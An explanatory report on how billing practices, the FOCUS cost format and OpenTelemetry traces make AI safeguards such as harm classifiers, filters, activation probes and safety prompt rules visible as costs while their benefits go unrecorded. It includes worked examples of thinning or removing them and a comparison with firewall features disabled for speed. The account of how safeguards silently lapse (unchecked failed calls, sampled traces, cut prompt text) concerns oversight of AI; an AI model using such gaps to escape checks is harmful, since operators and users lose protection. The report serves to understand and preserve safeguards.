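# How cost accounting and observability affect which AI safeguards are kept

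## How a safeguard comes to look like a cost

An AI safeguard is a check on an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions that is meant to prevent harm, such as a filter that reads a user's question before a chatbot answers it. Somebody has to pay for the computing each check uses, and many checks make the user wait longer. Companies differ in their cost accounting, including how they divide these costs among teams. They also differ in observability, the practice of recording what a running system does so that engineers can explain its speed, cost and failures, and some record the delay in more detail than others. Two companies can therefore run the same safeguard while only one has a manager who knows what it costs. These differences may affect which safeguards a company keeps, weakens or never installs.

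### What a safeguard uses up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists the main kinds of safeguard that work while an AI system is running. Content filters screen inputs and outputs. User monitors look for signs of misuse across a person's requests. Other monitors read the model's internal computations or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. A human in the loop approves or overrides decisions, and a sandbox limits what an AI agent can do, for instance by preventing it from posting on the internet. Developers also make models safer during training, but that work is not part of the cost of any single request.

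These safeguards have different drawbacks. A sandbox prevents the agent from doing certain tasks. Human review takes time and wages, and is impractical for a chat service with millions of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes in the same entry that they need extra computing power. Most filters are classifiers, models that score text or images as harmful or harmless. They use inference compute, the computing power used to answer requests rather than to train the model.

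The cost of running a safeguard depends heavily on its design. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a check built into the main model, found that running a second large guard model alongside the main one raised the cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the main model alone. The built-in check added 3.6 percent for text and 1.9 percent for inputs that include images. Small classifiers can be cheaper still. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) priced several at cloud server rental rates. The simplest cost $0.17 per million requests, while one based on a language model with two billion parameters cost about $14, or about 80 times as much. These estimates exclude idle server time, so real bills would be higher.

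### The monthly bill

Suppose an assistant answers 10 million requests a month at a cost of $0.010 each, or $100,000 in total. Its owner then adds a separate classifier at $0.002 per request, which costs $20,000 a month and raises the bill to $120,000.

Engineers attach labels called tags to computing resources so that billing software can sort spending by team, product or function. If the classifier has its own tag, a manager sees a $20,000 line, one sixth of the bill, and anyone looking for savings will consider it early. Without the tag, the company spends the same amount, but the manager sees only that the cost of an answer has risen from $0.010 to $0.012. Longer questions from users, or a price rise by the model's supplier, would look the same.

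A price of $0.002 per request is high for a classifier. It comes to $2,000 per million requests, nearly 150 times the $14 estimate above. At $14, the whole line item would be about $140 a month, which probably nobody would question. The higher price fits a check that calls a sizeable language model. At the worst ratio in *PGuard*, the guard would cost $170,000 a month, more than the assistant it guards. The worry about visible costs therefore applies strongly to some safeguards and barely at all to others, so an assessment of any case should start with the size of the line item.

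The tag is only the first step in cost attribution, which assigns each part of a shared bill to a team, product or function. Cost attribution is part of FinOps, the discipline of tracking and managing technology spending. Many practitioners work from guidance published by its trade body, the FinOps Foundation. The Foundation's *Invoicing & Chargeback* distinguishes showback, which reports a team's costs to it, from chargeback, which also charges them to the team's own budget. The guidance calls neither more mature, but for a safeguard the difference could be large, because a team under chargeback could spend the same money on something else.

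When a classifier serves several products, somebody also has to choose how to split its cost. The FinOps Foundation's *Managing Shared Cloud Costs* describes even splits and splits in proportion to use or spending. Suppose three products send 6 million, 3 million and 1 million of the 10 million requests. They pay $12,000, $6,000 and $2,000 for the classifier if the cost is split by use, or about $6,667 each if it is split evenly. The smallest product spends $10,000 on the model itself, so switching to an even split raises its surcharge for the safeguard from one fifth to two thirds. Its manager then has a reason to want to stop using the classifier, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

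A company can also knowingly pay for a shared item from a central budget instead of splitting the cost, an approach that the FinOps Foundation's *Allocation* calls "informed ignore." The FinOps Foundation warns that this can lead to waste, because shared resources easily stay switched on when no business unit bears their cost. The same neglect can protect a safeguard that no one inside the company defends.

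### The same check in milliseconds

Delay is recorded separately, in traces. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project for instrumenting software, defines a trace as the record of one request's path through a system, and a span as a single unit of work within it. To find out why a reply was slow, engineers open its trace and look for the long spans.

Suppose the assistant takes 600 milliseconds to respond, and the classifier needs 150 milliseconds before the assistant can start. The user waits 750 milliseconds, 25 percent longer than without the classifier. If the classifier has its own span, it appears first in the trace, with everything else after it.

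If the classifier and the assistant start together, the classifier finishes after 150 milliseconds and the assistant after 600. The software releases the answer once it has both, so the classifier adds no delay. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) measured this arrangement with three different guardrails, each running while the main model wrote a 200-token reply (a token is a word or part of one), and none of them added any delay. But they still used hardware. Running Llama Guard, an existing guard model, separately took up a second graphics processor and about 140 gibibytes of memory. An arrangement that needed no extra memory halved the number of requests the system could handle at once, from sixteen to eight. The parallel classifier in the worked example likewise still costs $20,000.

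Some checks cannot run in parallel because they have to read the finished answer. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe the checks that Uber runs on customer-facing agents. An input check must clear each request before the agent starts, and an output check must clear each response before the user gets it. Both are synchronous, so their delay adds directly to the response time. Pal and colleagues give this delay as one reason not to have a medium or large reasoning model judge every request. Designers can sometimes split the work. In *Protect* (2025), the system acts on the block-or-pass verdict at once and records the explanation asynchronously, after the decision, in a log or trace.

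How slow a safeguard looks also depends on which statistic engineers use. They often watch percentiles because an average hides the longest waits. One filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took 53 milliseconds on average, but its 99th percentile, the time that 99 percent of requests do not exceed, was 326 milliseconds. The filter would therefore look about six times slower on a dashboard that shows the 99th percentile than on one that shows the average.

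The percentage of time a safeguard adds also depends on the length of the job. *StepGuard* (2026), which checks the individual steps of an AI agent, took about 600 milliseconds per call and ran roughly four times per task. Each call took as long as the whole reply in the worked example, but together the calls made up only 7.24 percent of the total task time because agents take so long. *ADTGuard* (2026), which inspects a reply token by token as the model writes it, lengthened a request from 19.3 seconds to 21.7, an increase of 12.36 percent. A user might notice two extra seconds in a chat, but nobody would notice them in an overnight job.

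### The side of the account with nothing on it

Suppose the $20,000 classifier stops 100 harmful outputs a month. It breaks even if each of them would have caused $200 of loss on average:

break-even loss per case = monthly cost ÷ harmful outputs stopped = $20,000 ÷ 100 = $200

The classifier's cost is known exactly from an invoice. The number of harmful outputs it stops is less certain, because its log counts all blocks, including mistaken ones. If the classifier also blocks one legitimate request in every thousand, that makes 10,000 a month. At 50 cents each for annoyance and support work, these mistakes raise the true monthly cost from $20,000 to $25,000 and the break-even loss per harmful output from $200 to $250. Another defence might also have stopped some of the 100 harmful outputs. If the model itself would have refused 60 of them, the classifier prevented only 40, and the break-even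 loss is $500 at the original $20,000 cost.

An average of $200 also shows little about how the losses are spread over time. The classifier costs $2.4 million over ten years. If it prevents one $2.4 million disaster in that decade and nothing else, it breaks even, but an accurate monthly report would show no benefit in 119 of the 120 months.

No bill records the losses a safeguard prevents, such as a lawsuit that never began. A company can estimate them by having people grade a sample of blocked outputs, or by running the classifier in shadow mode, where it observes live traffic without blocking anything, and seeing what gets through. But someone has to commission that work, whereas the cost figure arrives every month without anyone asking for it. Some of the losses would also have fallen on outsiders, such as the target of a scam that the assistant helped to write. The *International AI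 Safety Report 2026* observes that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. Even a careful internal estimate of avoided losses could therefore be too low.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting trouble from this lopsided account needs four things to be true at once.

1. The cost is visible: somebody sees the price or the delay of the safeguard as a separate item. Evidence against this would be a run of safeguards that companies cut while the cost still lay buried in a larger total. General pressure to save money would then explain the cuts, and tagging would have little to do with it.
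2. The benefit is invisible, at least in the records that people consult when they look for savings. A company that puts a value on blocked outputs and sets it beside the bill at budget time would be a counterexample. A count of blocks on the safety team's own dashboard would not be enough.
3. The team that sees the cost can act on it. This fails wherever finance staff read the bill but only another department can change the setting, or where the model's supplier runs the filter and gives customers no switch.
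4. Nothing else protects the safeguard. A legal duty, a contract, a separate budget or an owner with a veto might each do so. To count as evidence, the protection must have held when somebody actually tried to save money. A policy that nobody has ever leaned on proves little.

If all four hold, the argument implies that there will be pressure to cut the safeguard. People may still keep it out of conscience, habit or fear of bad publicity.

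The prediction is hard to test for two reasons. First, teams also drop filters that block too many innocent requests, so a dropped filter supports the argument only if cost or delay was part of the reason. Second, seeing a safeguard's cost or delay can help the team keep it. A manager who had feared a cost of $20,000 and finds it is $140 will probably stop questioning it, and an engineer who can see which step is slow knows where to start making it faster. The clearest evidence would come from following the same team before and after the cost got its own line, or from comparing teams that differ in little else.

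### Drift, and prevention without credit

The worry is much older than AI. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, wanted to explain why major accidents kept happening in industries full of precautions. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures a workplace as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, a workload that staff will not accept, and the limit of acceptable performance, which can cause an accident if crossed. People move around inside this space as they try small changes to how they work. Management pushes for efficiency and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures move them toward the accident boundary, while safety campaigns counteract this only for as long as they last.

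Rasmussen's account of layered defences is the part of his work most relevant to AI safeguards. When several protections overlap, breaching one has no immediate visible effect because the others still hold. Nobody notices the breach, and when cost pressure dominates, the defences decay over the years. How close one department is to the boundary of safe operation depends on what other departments have done with their own defences. Rasmussen traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbour berths and schedules. People in separate parts of the business made these decisions, each trying to be cost-effective and none able to see the whole. The same could happen with AI if one team dropped its output filter because the model refuses most bad requests anyway, while another team relaxed the model's refusals because there is an output filter.

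Rasmussen did not think wider safety margins would solve this, because people adapt and use them up. He wanted the boundaries made explicit so that people working near them could see them. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," he wrote. The company in the worked example tracks its spending to the cent but barely measures how close it is to harm.

The evidence for the model is weaker than its influence suggests. Rasmussen drew on inquiries into disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, but such inquiries do not show how many firms faced the same cost pressure and did not drift. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later used a simulation to reproduce the drift he described. This shows that the forces he named are sufficient to produce drift, but not that they are at work in a given company.

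Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain why the benefit goes missing in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, whose title quotes an engineer at a car company. In more than a dozen detailed case studies, in industries from telecommunications to oil, the two management scholars repeatedly found the same sequence. A manager who is behind on output skips scheduled maintenance. Output rises at once because the machines keep running instead of stopping for service. The machines take months to wear, and during that time the shortcut appears to have no downside. Then breakdowns increase, repairs take up the time left for maintenance, and breakdowns increase again.

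Managers also overrate a policy when they can't see the harm it does. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who presses staff for the equivalent of six more hours of work a week and gets it. Two of those hours come from extra effort and four from skipped training and improvement. The manager can't see what was skipped, credits all six hours to the pressure, and so overrates the policy by a factor of three. Similarly, a team that switches off the $20,000 classifier sees the saving in next month's bill, while any harm comes later and shows up somewhere else.

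The same paper contains the best evidence that companies can keep up prevention under cost pressure when someone measures what it prevents. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance than the leaders of its industry, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran less of the time. A team built a simulation of the problem, turned it into a role-playing game and took some 1,200 employees through it by the end of 1992. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at the plants that adopted the programme and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not. A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, used a version of the same training. Its maintenance costs rose 30 percent in the first six months, but managers kept going because the game had prepared them for results to get worse before they improved. Pump failures fell from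 more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. Measurement was not always enough to protect the programme, since company-wide job cuts at Du Pont later weakened it despite savings of more than $350 million a year.

Managers may learn more slowly from neglecting AI safeguards than from neglecting maintenance. Neglected pumps break often, and they break in the manager's own plant. A harmful AI output may be rare and may hurt someone the company never hears from, so the company may take longer to learn that the safeguard was needed, if it learns at all. However, the benefit of some AI safeguards is easier to document. A maintenance crew can't identify the particular breakdowns it prevented, but a classifier logs every output it blocks, so an AI team at least has data from which to start estimating the benefit.

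### Five outcomes

When a safeguard has a price, a team may keep it unchanged, rebuild it more cheaply, thin it, remove it or never adopt it. A thinned safeguard still runs, but it checks less traffic, checks later or uses a weaker model. The table applies each outcome to the worked example. The weaker model's price and catch rate are invented for illustration, and the rebuilt version uses the 3.6 percent overhead from *PGuard*.

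| Outcome | What the team does | Monthly cost | Harmful outputs stopped before the user sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopted | Prices the classifier and leaves it out | $0 | 0 |
| Removed | Runs it for a while, then switches it off | $0 | 0 |
| Thinned: less traffic | Checks one request in ten, at random | $2,000 | about 10 |
| Thinned: later check | Checks after the reply has gone out | $20,000 | 0 |
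| Thinned: weaker model | Swaps in a cheaper classifier that misses more | $5,000 | 60 |
| Rebuilt more cheaply | Gets the same detection from a leaner design | $3,600 | 100 |
| Kept unchanged | Leaves it as it is | $20,000 | 100 |

Thinning a safeguard is sometimes reasonable. The weaker model breaks even if each harmful output it stops would have caused an average loss of $83, compared with $200 for the original. The original stops 40 more outputs at $375 each, and whether that is worth it depends on the harm they would have done. Random sampling is a worse deal because the break-even loss stays at $200 and 90 harmful outputs reach users. Checking after the fact saves the 150 milliseconds but no money, though a company can still use the results to close abusive accounts.

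In practice, the hardest distinction to make is between a weaker model and a cheaper rebuild, because both look identical on the bill. Telling them apart requires measuring detection before and after the change. *PGuard* reports a measurement for its text version, which scored 0.848 on a measure that combines missed harms with false alarms, against 0.840 for a dedicated guard model called Qwen3Guard-Gen. On those benchmarks it qualifies as a rebuild. Other methods include cascades, which send only suspicious cases to an expensive check, and activation probes, which are tiny classifiers that use numbers the main model has already computed. A team that adopts any of these methods still has to test detection to know whether it has weakened its safeguard.

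Safeguards that a team never adopted are the hardest to find afterwards. Removing a safeguard leaves deleted code and a drop in spending, but rejecting a classifier because of its quoted price leaves at most an old email. Any count of safeguards lost to cost will therefore probably miss most of those that were never adopted.

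## What AI bills and traces record about safeguards

A manager who wants to know what a safeguard costs has to rely on invoices, which AI suppliers write to get paid, and traces, which engineers collect to find faults. The main fields in both show which model ran and how much text it handled, but not why somebody ran it, so a safety check can look the same as an ordinary answer.

### From the invoice to the cost of an answer

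AI suppliers usually charge by the token. They send the customer a billing file whose rows give the product, period, number of tokens and price. If a company's assistant and its classifier call the same model through the same account, their tokens can be counted in the same rows, and the company then can't tell from the billing file alone how many each used.

Tags help less with calls to a supplier's model than with ordinary cloud computing. An engineer can tag a server that runs a classifier, but when the model runs on the supplier's servers, the customer has no server to tag. The company has to identify the caller instead, for instance by giving the classifier its own API key, a secret code sent with each request. Some suppliers now offer more detail. Amazon's Bedrock, a service for running AI models, can attribute costs to individual apps, agents and users, according to *FinOps X 2026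 recap* (2026), a conference report by Flexera, which sells cost-management software. A company could probably set up its classifier as a separate app, but it would have to do so before the charges arrive.

The company then divides shared costs among its products, either reports them to teams (showback) or bills teams for them (chargeback), and calculates a unit cost, such as the cost per answer. None of these steps can separate costs that the company did not distinguish at the start. If the classifier and the assistant share an API key, for example, the final figure still combines their costs.

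### Who is looking for savings

Almost everyone who manages cloud costs professionally now manages AI costs too. In the FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026*, a survey with 1,192 respondents, 98 percent reported managing AI spending, up from 63 percent in 2025 and 31 percent in 2024. Some of the 98 percent may only have plans to, because the question covered both what teams manage today and what they will manage in the next 12 months. The Foundation also lists only 693 answers for the AI section. The respondents come from companies that already have someone tracking technology costs, and nearly half work at large enterprises, so the survey shows little about very small start-ups.

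The FinOps Foundation reports that many of these organisations have told their FinOps teams to pay for AI out of savings elsewhere, but it gives no percentage. Some respondents added that the easy savings are gone. One wrote that the "big rocks" of waste had been dealt with and that the many smaller opportunities left take more effort. A team in that position might well examine a $20,000 classifier as a possible saving when it would have ignored it two years earlier.

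Cost pressure can build quickly. According to Flexera, the Foundation's executive director, J.R. Storment, said at its June 2026 conference that Uber's technology chief had revealed that the company spent its whole AI budget in four months. Uber also runs the synchronous input and output checks described earlier, but Flexera's account doesn't link the overspending to those checks or suggest that Uber weakened them.

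One survey comment about limiting "guardrails" probably refers to spending controls rather than AI safeguards. A respondent at a technology company wrote that "we are limiting guardrails not to slow down innovation and progress." The survey was about spending, and the comment was about where the company invests in AI.

CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, surveyed 475 senior leaders at organisations that already used cloud computing and AI heavily, and found that 78 percent include AI spending in their general cloud costs. This is compatible with the Foundation's 98 percent, since a team can be responsible for AI spending and still see it only as part of a larger total. CloudZero has a commercial interest in the finding, and 85 percent of the organisations had formal AI budgets, so many of them must have at least a rough idea of their total AI spending. Still, a company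 that hasn't separated AI costs from those of storage and databases is unlikely to have separated the cost of a classifier from that of an assistant. If the 78 percent is about right, most of these companies can't see what a safeguard costs in their main accounts, though an engineer may know the figure from a supplier's website. The argument that visible costs lead to cuts therefore doesn't yet apply to them.

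CloudZero found that the share of organisations using chargeback, which makes teams pay for what they use, rose from 45 to 64 percent in a year. When the charges lump different costs together, a team is under pressure to save without knowing where its money goes.

Cost managers also find it hard to give people credit for prevention. "Once you fix it, it's gone," one told the FinOps Foundation, asking how developers could get credit for waste that they prevent. One remedy under discussion is to track each team's unit cost and reduce the chargeback of the best performers. In the worked example, however, a team that switches off the classifier lowers the cost of an answer by 17 percent, and could earn a discount for removing a safeguard unless the formula also counted what the classifier had stopped.

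### A billing format with no place for AI safeguards

Billing files from different suppliers use different column names. The FinOps Foundation supports a common format, the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS). In the Linux Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026), about 68 percent of respondents whose organisations spend at least $100 million use FOCUS or are experimenting with it. The project's steering committee ratified the latest published version, 1.4, on 4 June 2026. *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026) explains that this version mainly helps finance departments match usage to invoices and compare purchase commitments.

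FOCUS has columns for the number of tokens, the product code that identifies the model and its price, and the amount billed. Since version 1.3, suppliers can also use it to show how they split a shared cost, according to the FinOps Foundation's *What is FOCUS?* FOCUS has no column for latency. The times in a billing row mark the hour or day that a charge covers, so a classifier that delays every user by half a second looks the same in the bill as one that delays nobody.

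FOCUS also has no category for AI safeguards. The FinOps Foundation's *Service Subcategory* lists more than 80 permitted labels, and suppliers must choose exactly one for each service. The AI labels are platforms, bots, generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and "other." Content moderation appears once, as an example of what a bot might do. A supplier could reasonably put a harm classifier under bots, machine learning or generative AI, or under threat detection in the security category. A customer who added up the charges under any one of these labels would get the wrong total for safeguards.

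Spending on older kinds of protection is easier to track. Firewalls and anti-malware tools have their own billing label, "Network Security," and the identity software that controls who may log in has another. A company can therefore total its firewall spending across suppliers without creating any tags. For AI safeguards, it has to create a tag and apply it consistently, though this at least lets it decide how visible the cost becomes.

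None of the planned additions to FOCUS 1.5 is a label for safeguards, but some would make classifiers easier to find in a bill. The FinOps Foundation's *What’s coming in FOCUS 1.5, and what is not* gives 3 December 2026 as the planned ratification date. Version 1.5 adds properties for the model's developer, family and version, and a column for the credential behind a charge, such as an API key. A customer could then find the cost of a specialised guard model by searching for its name, or the cost of a classifier with its own key by searching for that key. Searching by name may not work because the model properties are optional. Searching by key also has limits, because many companies send all their AI traffic through a single gateway, a program that forwards requests to suppliers. If the gateway uses one key for everything, the bill identifies only the gateway.

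### One request through a trace

Traces contain more detail than bills. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define how software should record a call to a generative AI model. Each call has its own record, called a span, named after the type of operation and the model. According to OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, the main fields cover the model, the tokens and the duration. OpenTelemetry still classes this span as in development, so the details may change.

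| Information | FOCUS 1.4 billing row | Main OpenTelemetry fields for a model call |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | ConsumedQuantity and ConsumedUnit | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens, gen_ai.client.token.usage |
| Model | Product code (SkuId) | gen_ai.request.model |
| Duration | None | gen_ai.client.operation.duration |
| Cost | BilledCost, EffectiveCost | None; engineers multiply tokens by price |
| Whether the call is a safeguard | None; the customer can add a tag | None; engineers can add a label |
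| The safeguard's verdict | None | None; engineers can add a label |

Suppose that an assistant has three safeguards. The company runs a classifier on each question, as a separate model call. An outside supplier runs the assistant's model, along with a built-in filter that checks the reply and an activation probe. The company's trace would look like this:

```
whole request                   750 ms
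├── classifier call             150 ms
└── assistant's model call      600 ms
```

The 600 milliseconds include the time taken by the filter and the probe. If the filter takes 50 milliseconds, the company's engineers will conclude that the model is slow, because they cannot see that the request would take 550 milliseconds without the filter. The supplier's engineers can record the filter as a span in their internal traces because it is a separate program that starts and stops.

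The probe would be hard to time even for them. The simplest kind multiplies numbers the model has already computed by fixed weights and adds up the results. In a model with 70 billion parameters and 8,192 such numbers per token, that is roughly one ten-millionth of the arithmetic the model already does. The delay is far too small to distinguish from the normal variation between requests.

So the company can measure how long its own classifier takes, but not how long the supplier's safeguards take. An engineer assigned to make the assistant faster will start with the classifier, which is visible in the trace and under the company's control, even if the supplier's filter is slower.

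Even the classifier's span may be hard to recognise. A reader can identify a specialised guard model by its name, but the span of a general-purpose model instructed to look for harm looks like any other call.

Some vendors have added the missing labels. NVIDIA's software for running checks, which it calls rails, can create spans for each request, each action within a rail and each model call. It can also mark a rail's span when the rail blocked the request. Microsoft offers a guardrail span for AI agents, with a data type for the decision. A company that uses these products can search its traces for every block, but only if it has the right settings. For example, NVIDIA's software produces a flat list of measurements instead of nested spans when its older format is switched on.

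The way these spans nest can make a safeguard look faster or slower than it is. Microsoft recommends placing the guardrail's span inside the span of the step it protects. A chart that shows only the outer spans would then include the guardrail's time in the model's. In NVIDIA's layout, the outermost span is called "guardrails.request." If the assistant's model runs inside it, the same kind of chart would show 750 milliseconds under "guardrails" when the check took only 150, and a reader could blame the safeguard for five times its real delay.

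Traces can also show that a safeguard has stopped working. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring company Datadog, uses records from more than a thousand of the company's customers. In March 2026, 2 percent of their model calls returned an error, and almost a third of those errors came from exceeding a supplier's rate limit, the maximum number of calls it accepts in a given time. A safeguard that runs as a separate classifier adds a call to every request, which uses up the same limit faster.

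When a check fails to run, some software blocks the request and some lets it through, and few people outside the engineering team will know which a given system does. If 2 percent of classifier calls failed in a system with 10 million requests a month, and the software let those requests through without trying again, 200,000 would go unchecked without anyone having decided to check fewer. The bill would probably fall slightly, because suppliers don't usually charge for calls they reject.

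### Safety rules in the prompt

Companies also write safety rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request. The supplier counts these rules as ordinary input rather than as a separate check, so they cost money but never get their own span or billing row. By counting characters and dividing by four, Datadog estimated that system prompts make up 69 percent of input tokens in its customers' traces. It did not measure how much of that text concerned safety rather than, for example, how to use tools.

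Safety rules in a system prompt can cost enough to notice. If the rules take up 300 tokens and the supplier charges $1 per million input tokens, they cost $3,000 a month at 10 million requests. Datadog advises companies to shorten system prompts where they can, and an engineer who follows this advice may well cut some safety text without thinking of it as removing a protection.

Datadog also recommends caching, in which the supplier stores the processed prompt and charges less to reuse it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the rules would cost about $300 without any change to their wording. Only 28 percent of calls to models that support caching used it, so many companies could probably make this saving before editing the rules.

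### What a 1 percent sample leaves out

Storing every trace is expensive, so engineers often keep a random sample. Suppose a company keeps 1 percent of the traces from its 10 million monthly requests, or 100,000 traces. Nearly all of them include a span for the classifier, so the company can estimate the classifier's average delay and token use very precisely.

The same 1 percent sample contains almost no evidence of the classifier's benefit. If the classifier stops 100 harmful outputs a month, the company will keep a record of one on average. There is about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that it keeps none, in which case an engineer who searched that month's traces would find no sign that the classifier had stopped anything harmful.

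The few blocks kept in the sample will also make the classifier look bad. Of the 10,000 legitimate requests that the classifier blocks by mistake each month, the sample keeps about 100, so the engineer would find about 100 annoyed customers for each harmful output stopped. That ratio is accurate, but one example of harm shows little of what the classifier prevents. It might be a crude insult, while the 99 missing cases include instructions for a serious fraud.

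Collecting data for longer improves the estimate only slowly. Over a year the classifier stops 1,200 harmful outputs, and the sample will usually include between 6 and 19 of them, which scales up to an estimate of 600 to 1,900. The classifier costs $240,000 a year, so at the low estimate it breaks even if each harmful output would have cost the company $400, and at the high estimate if each would have cost about $126. The company might therefore keep or drop the classifier depending on which estimate the sample happens to produce.

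A simple counter can record every block before the software discards the traces, and it takes almost no storage. But it doesn't save the text, so nobody can check later which blocks were right. It is better to choose which traces to keep after each request finishes, and to keep all the blocked ones. In this example, that means keeping about 110,000 traces instead of 100,000, or 10 percent more storage, although the system also has to hold every trace briefly until that choice is made.

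Engineers who already choose traces this way often keep those of slow and failed requests. That rule would miss most blocks. When a classifier stops a question before the assistant starts, the request ends after 150 milliseconds without an error, so the monitoring software treats it as fast and successful. Engineers have to add a separate rule to keep traces of blocked requests.

Teams may also have to turn on the recording of prompts and responses, which OpenObserve notes is opt-in under the OpenTelemetry conventions. There are good privacy reasons to leave it off, since users type medical and financial details into chatbots. But without the text, nobody can judge from a trace that shows a block whether the block prevented any harm.

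### The price of keeping records

Logs and traces also cost money, and people looking for savings are examining that cost. In a FinOps Foundation survey, data platforms and AI were the software services that respondents managed most actively, followed by observability and security tools. Managing a cost doesn't have to mean cutting it, and the survey doesn't report how many teams kept fewer traces or deleted logs sooner.

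Observability has its own label in FOCUS, so a company can total its spending on monitoring more easily than its spending on AI safeguards. If it keeps fewer traces to save money, it may lose its evidence of what the safeguards prevent, and the monthly report will show the saving but not the lost evidence.

More detailed cost data would also be expensive to collect. Billing data for each user, session and request is far larger than a monthly summary. In SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026), Shawn Alpay, who directs data engineering at the FinOps Foundation, warned that collecting it could account for a noticeable part of a customer's costs. His group was considering whether to create a new dataset for this purpose or connect FOCUS with OpenTelemetry.

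With such a connection, each span would have a price, so any classifier labeled as a guardrail would automatically have a cost per request, even if nobody meant to draw attention to it.

### When a separate line helps

Cost managers make spending visible as a step towards reducing it. Respondents to a FinOps Foundation survey ranked allocating costs to their owners as their top priority for software subscriptions, licences, data centres and data platforms, and ranked ways of lowering those costs further down. A team that lists an expensive safeguard as a separate cost should expect questions about it.

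A safeguard without its own line on the bill might go unnoticed for years. CloudZero reports that most organisations can't forecast their AI spending to within 25 percent. An error of that size could hide a classifier that adds 20 percent to the cost of an assistant.

But managers can also wrongly blame a safeguard for rising costs when its cost isn't listed separately. Datadog found that the number of tokens per request more than doubled in a year for its typical customer. Suppose that longer prompts raise the cost of the assistant's answer from $0.010 to $0.016, while the classifier, which reads only the user's question, stays at $0.002. The total rises 50 percent, from $0.012 to $0.018. A manager who sees only the total may suspect the classifier because it runs on every request. With separate figures, the manager can see that the classifier didn't contribute to the increase and that its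 share of the cost fell from a sixth to a ninth.

It is still unclear which effect is stronger in practice. Neither survey tracked a safeguard before and after it got its own line item, and CloudZero's figures suggest that most companies can't yet make this comparison.

The cheapest safeguards may never get a separate line in a bill or trace. An activation probe adds nothing noticeable to either, so nobody will remove it to save money, but its loss may also go unnoticed. An engineer who moves an assistant to a new model and forgets to rebuild the probe will see the same costs and response times as before.

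## Firewall and processor protections switched off for speed

Most companies can't yet see what their AI safeguards cost, so the better-documented cases of people giving up protection come from older technology. Network administrators have switched off parts of their firewalls because users complained about slow networks. In 2025 Canonical and Intel dropped a protection against attacks on processors because it slowed calculations. In both cases, people were reacting to lost speed rather than to a bill.

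### Why inspecting traffic slows it down

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks each with an address label and some content. A basic firewall reads only the label. It checks the sender, destination and connection type against a list of rules, then passes or drops the packet, which takes little computation. Deep packet inspection also reads the content. The firewall must put a connection's packets back in order, work out whether they belong to a web page, an email or a file, and search them for patterns that match known attacks. The traffic waits while this happens, as a chatbot's answer waits for a synchronous check.

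In October 2014, the testing company Miercom measured how much security features slow firewalls down. Deep packet inspection reduced throughput, the amount of traffic a firewall can handle in a given time, by an average of 35 percent, according to Dark Reading's *The Performance Penalties of Bloatware-Based Next-Gen Firewalls* (2014). With antivirus scanning and application control also running, the loss was 75 percent. To run all three at the original speed, a company would need four times the firewall capacity.

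Buyers often discovered this only after installation. James Arlen, a security consultant, told IT World Canada that most vendors quote a speed measured with a minimal set of rules. A company that chose its firewall by that speed would have no spare capacity for the features that made it worth buying. Arlen put half the blame for switching features off on IT departments and half on the vendors and resellers who recommend hardware too weak to run them.

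### What 504 IT professionals admitted

In October 2014, the security company McAfee, then part of Intel, published a survey of 504 IT professionals. Sixty percent said security drove the design of their company's network. Yet more than a third admitted they had turned firewall features off, or declined to turn them on, to make the network faster.

Press reports gave several other totals. TechCentral.ie's *Firewall admins turning off security to boost performance* reported that 32 percent had switched something off. Channel Daily News reported that 42 percent of organisations did so "knowingly or un-knowingly," and Tech Monitor reported that almost 60 percent had disabled nothing. The three figures are compatible if 32 percent of these professionals answered yes, 58 percent answered no and about 10 percent did not know whether their own organisation had weakened its firewall.

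Even fewer people may have known about features that nobody had ever switched on. Channel Daily News reported that about half of respondents either said their organisation had declined to enable some functions to preserve speed or did not know whether it had. That share was higher than for features switched off later, perhaps because fewer people remember a decision about a feature that never ran.

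SC Media's *Operators disable firewall features to increase network performance, survey finds* broke the answers down by feature. Respondents could choose more than one.

| Feature | What it does | Share who disabled it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep packet inspection | Reads the content of traffic and blocks attacks | 31% |
| Anti-spam | Filters junk email | 29% |
| VPN | Encrypts connections from outside the office | 28% |
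| Data filtering | Looks for sensitive data leaving the company | 28% |
| Antivirus | Scans files for malicious software | 28% |
| URL filtering | Blocks dangerous or forbidden websites | 27% |
| User visibility | Links traffic to individual users | 23% |
| Application awareness | Identifies which program is sending traffic | 23% |

These numbers are oddly close together. If they are shares of all 504 respondents, and only 32 percent had switched anything off, then those people had disabled nearly seven of the eight features on average. Some administrators may have done that, but it seems unlikely for the whole group. The percentages may instead cover only the people who had disabled something. In that case about 10 percent of all respondents had disabled deep packet inspection, a third of the headline figure, though the ranking of the features would be the same on either reading.

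Not everyone who switched off a feature lost protection. A company whose email provider already filters spam loses little protection by disabling the firewall's spam filter, and a company with no remote staff may not need the VPN. Deep packet inspection is harder to replace because it checks for attacks inside traffic that the address rules have already let through.

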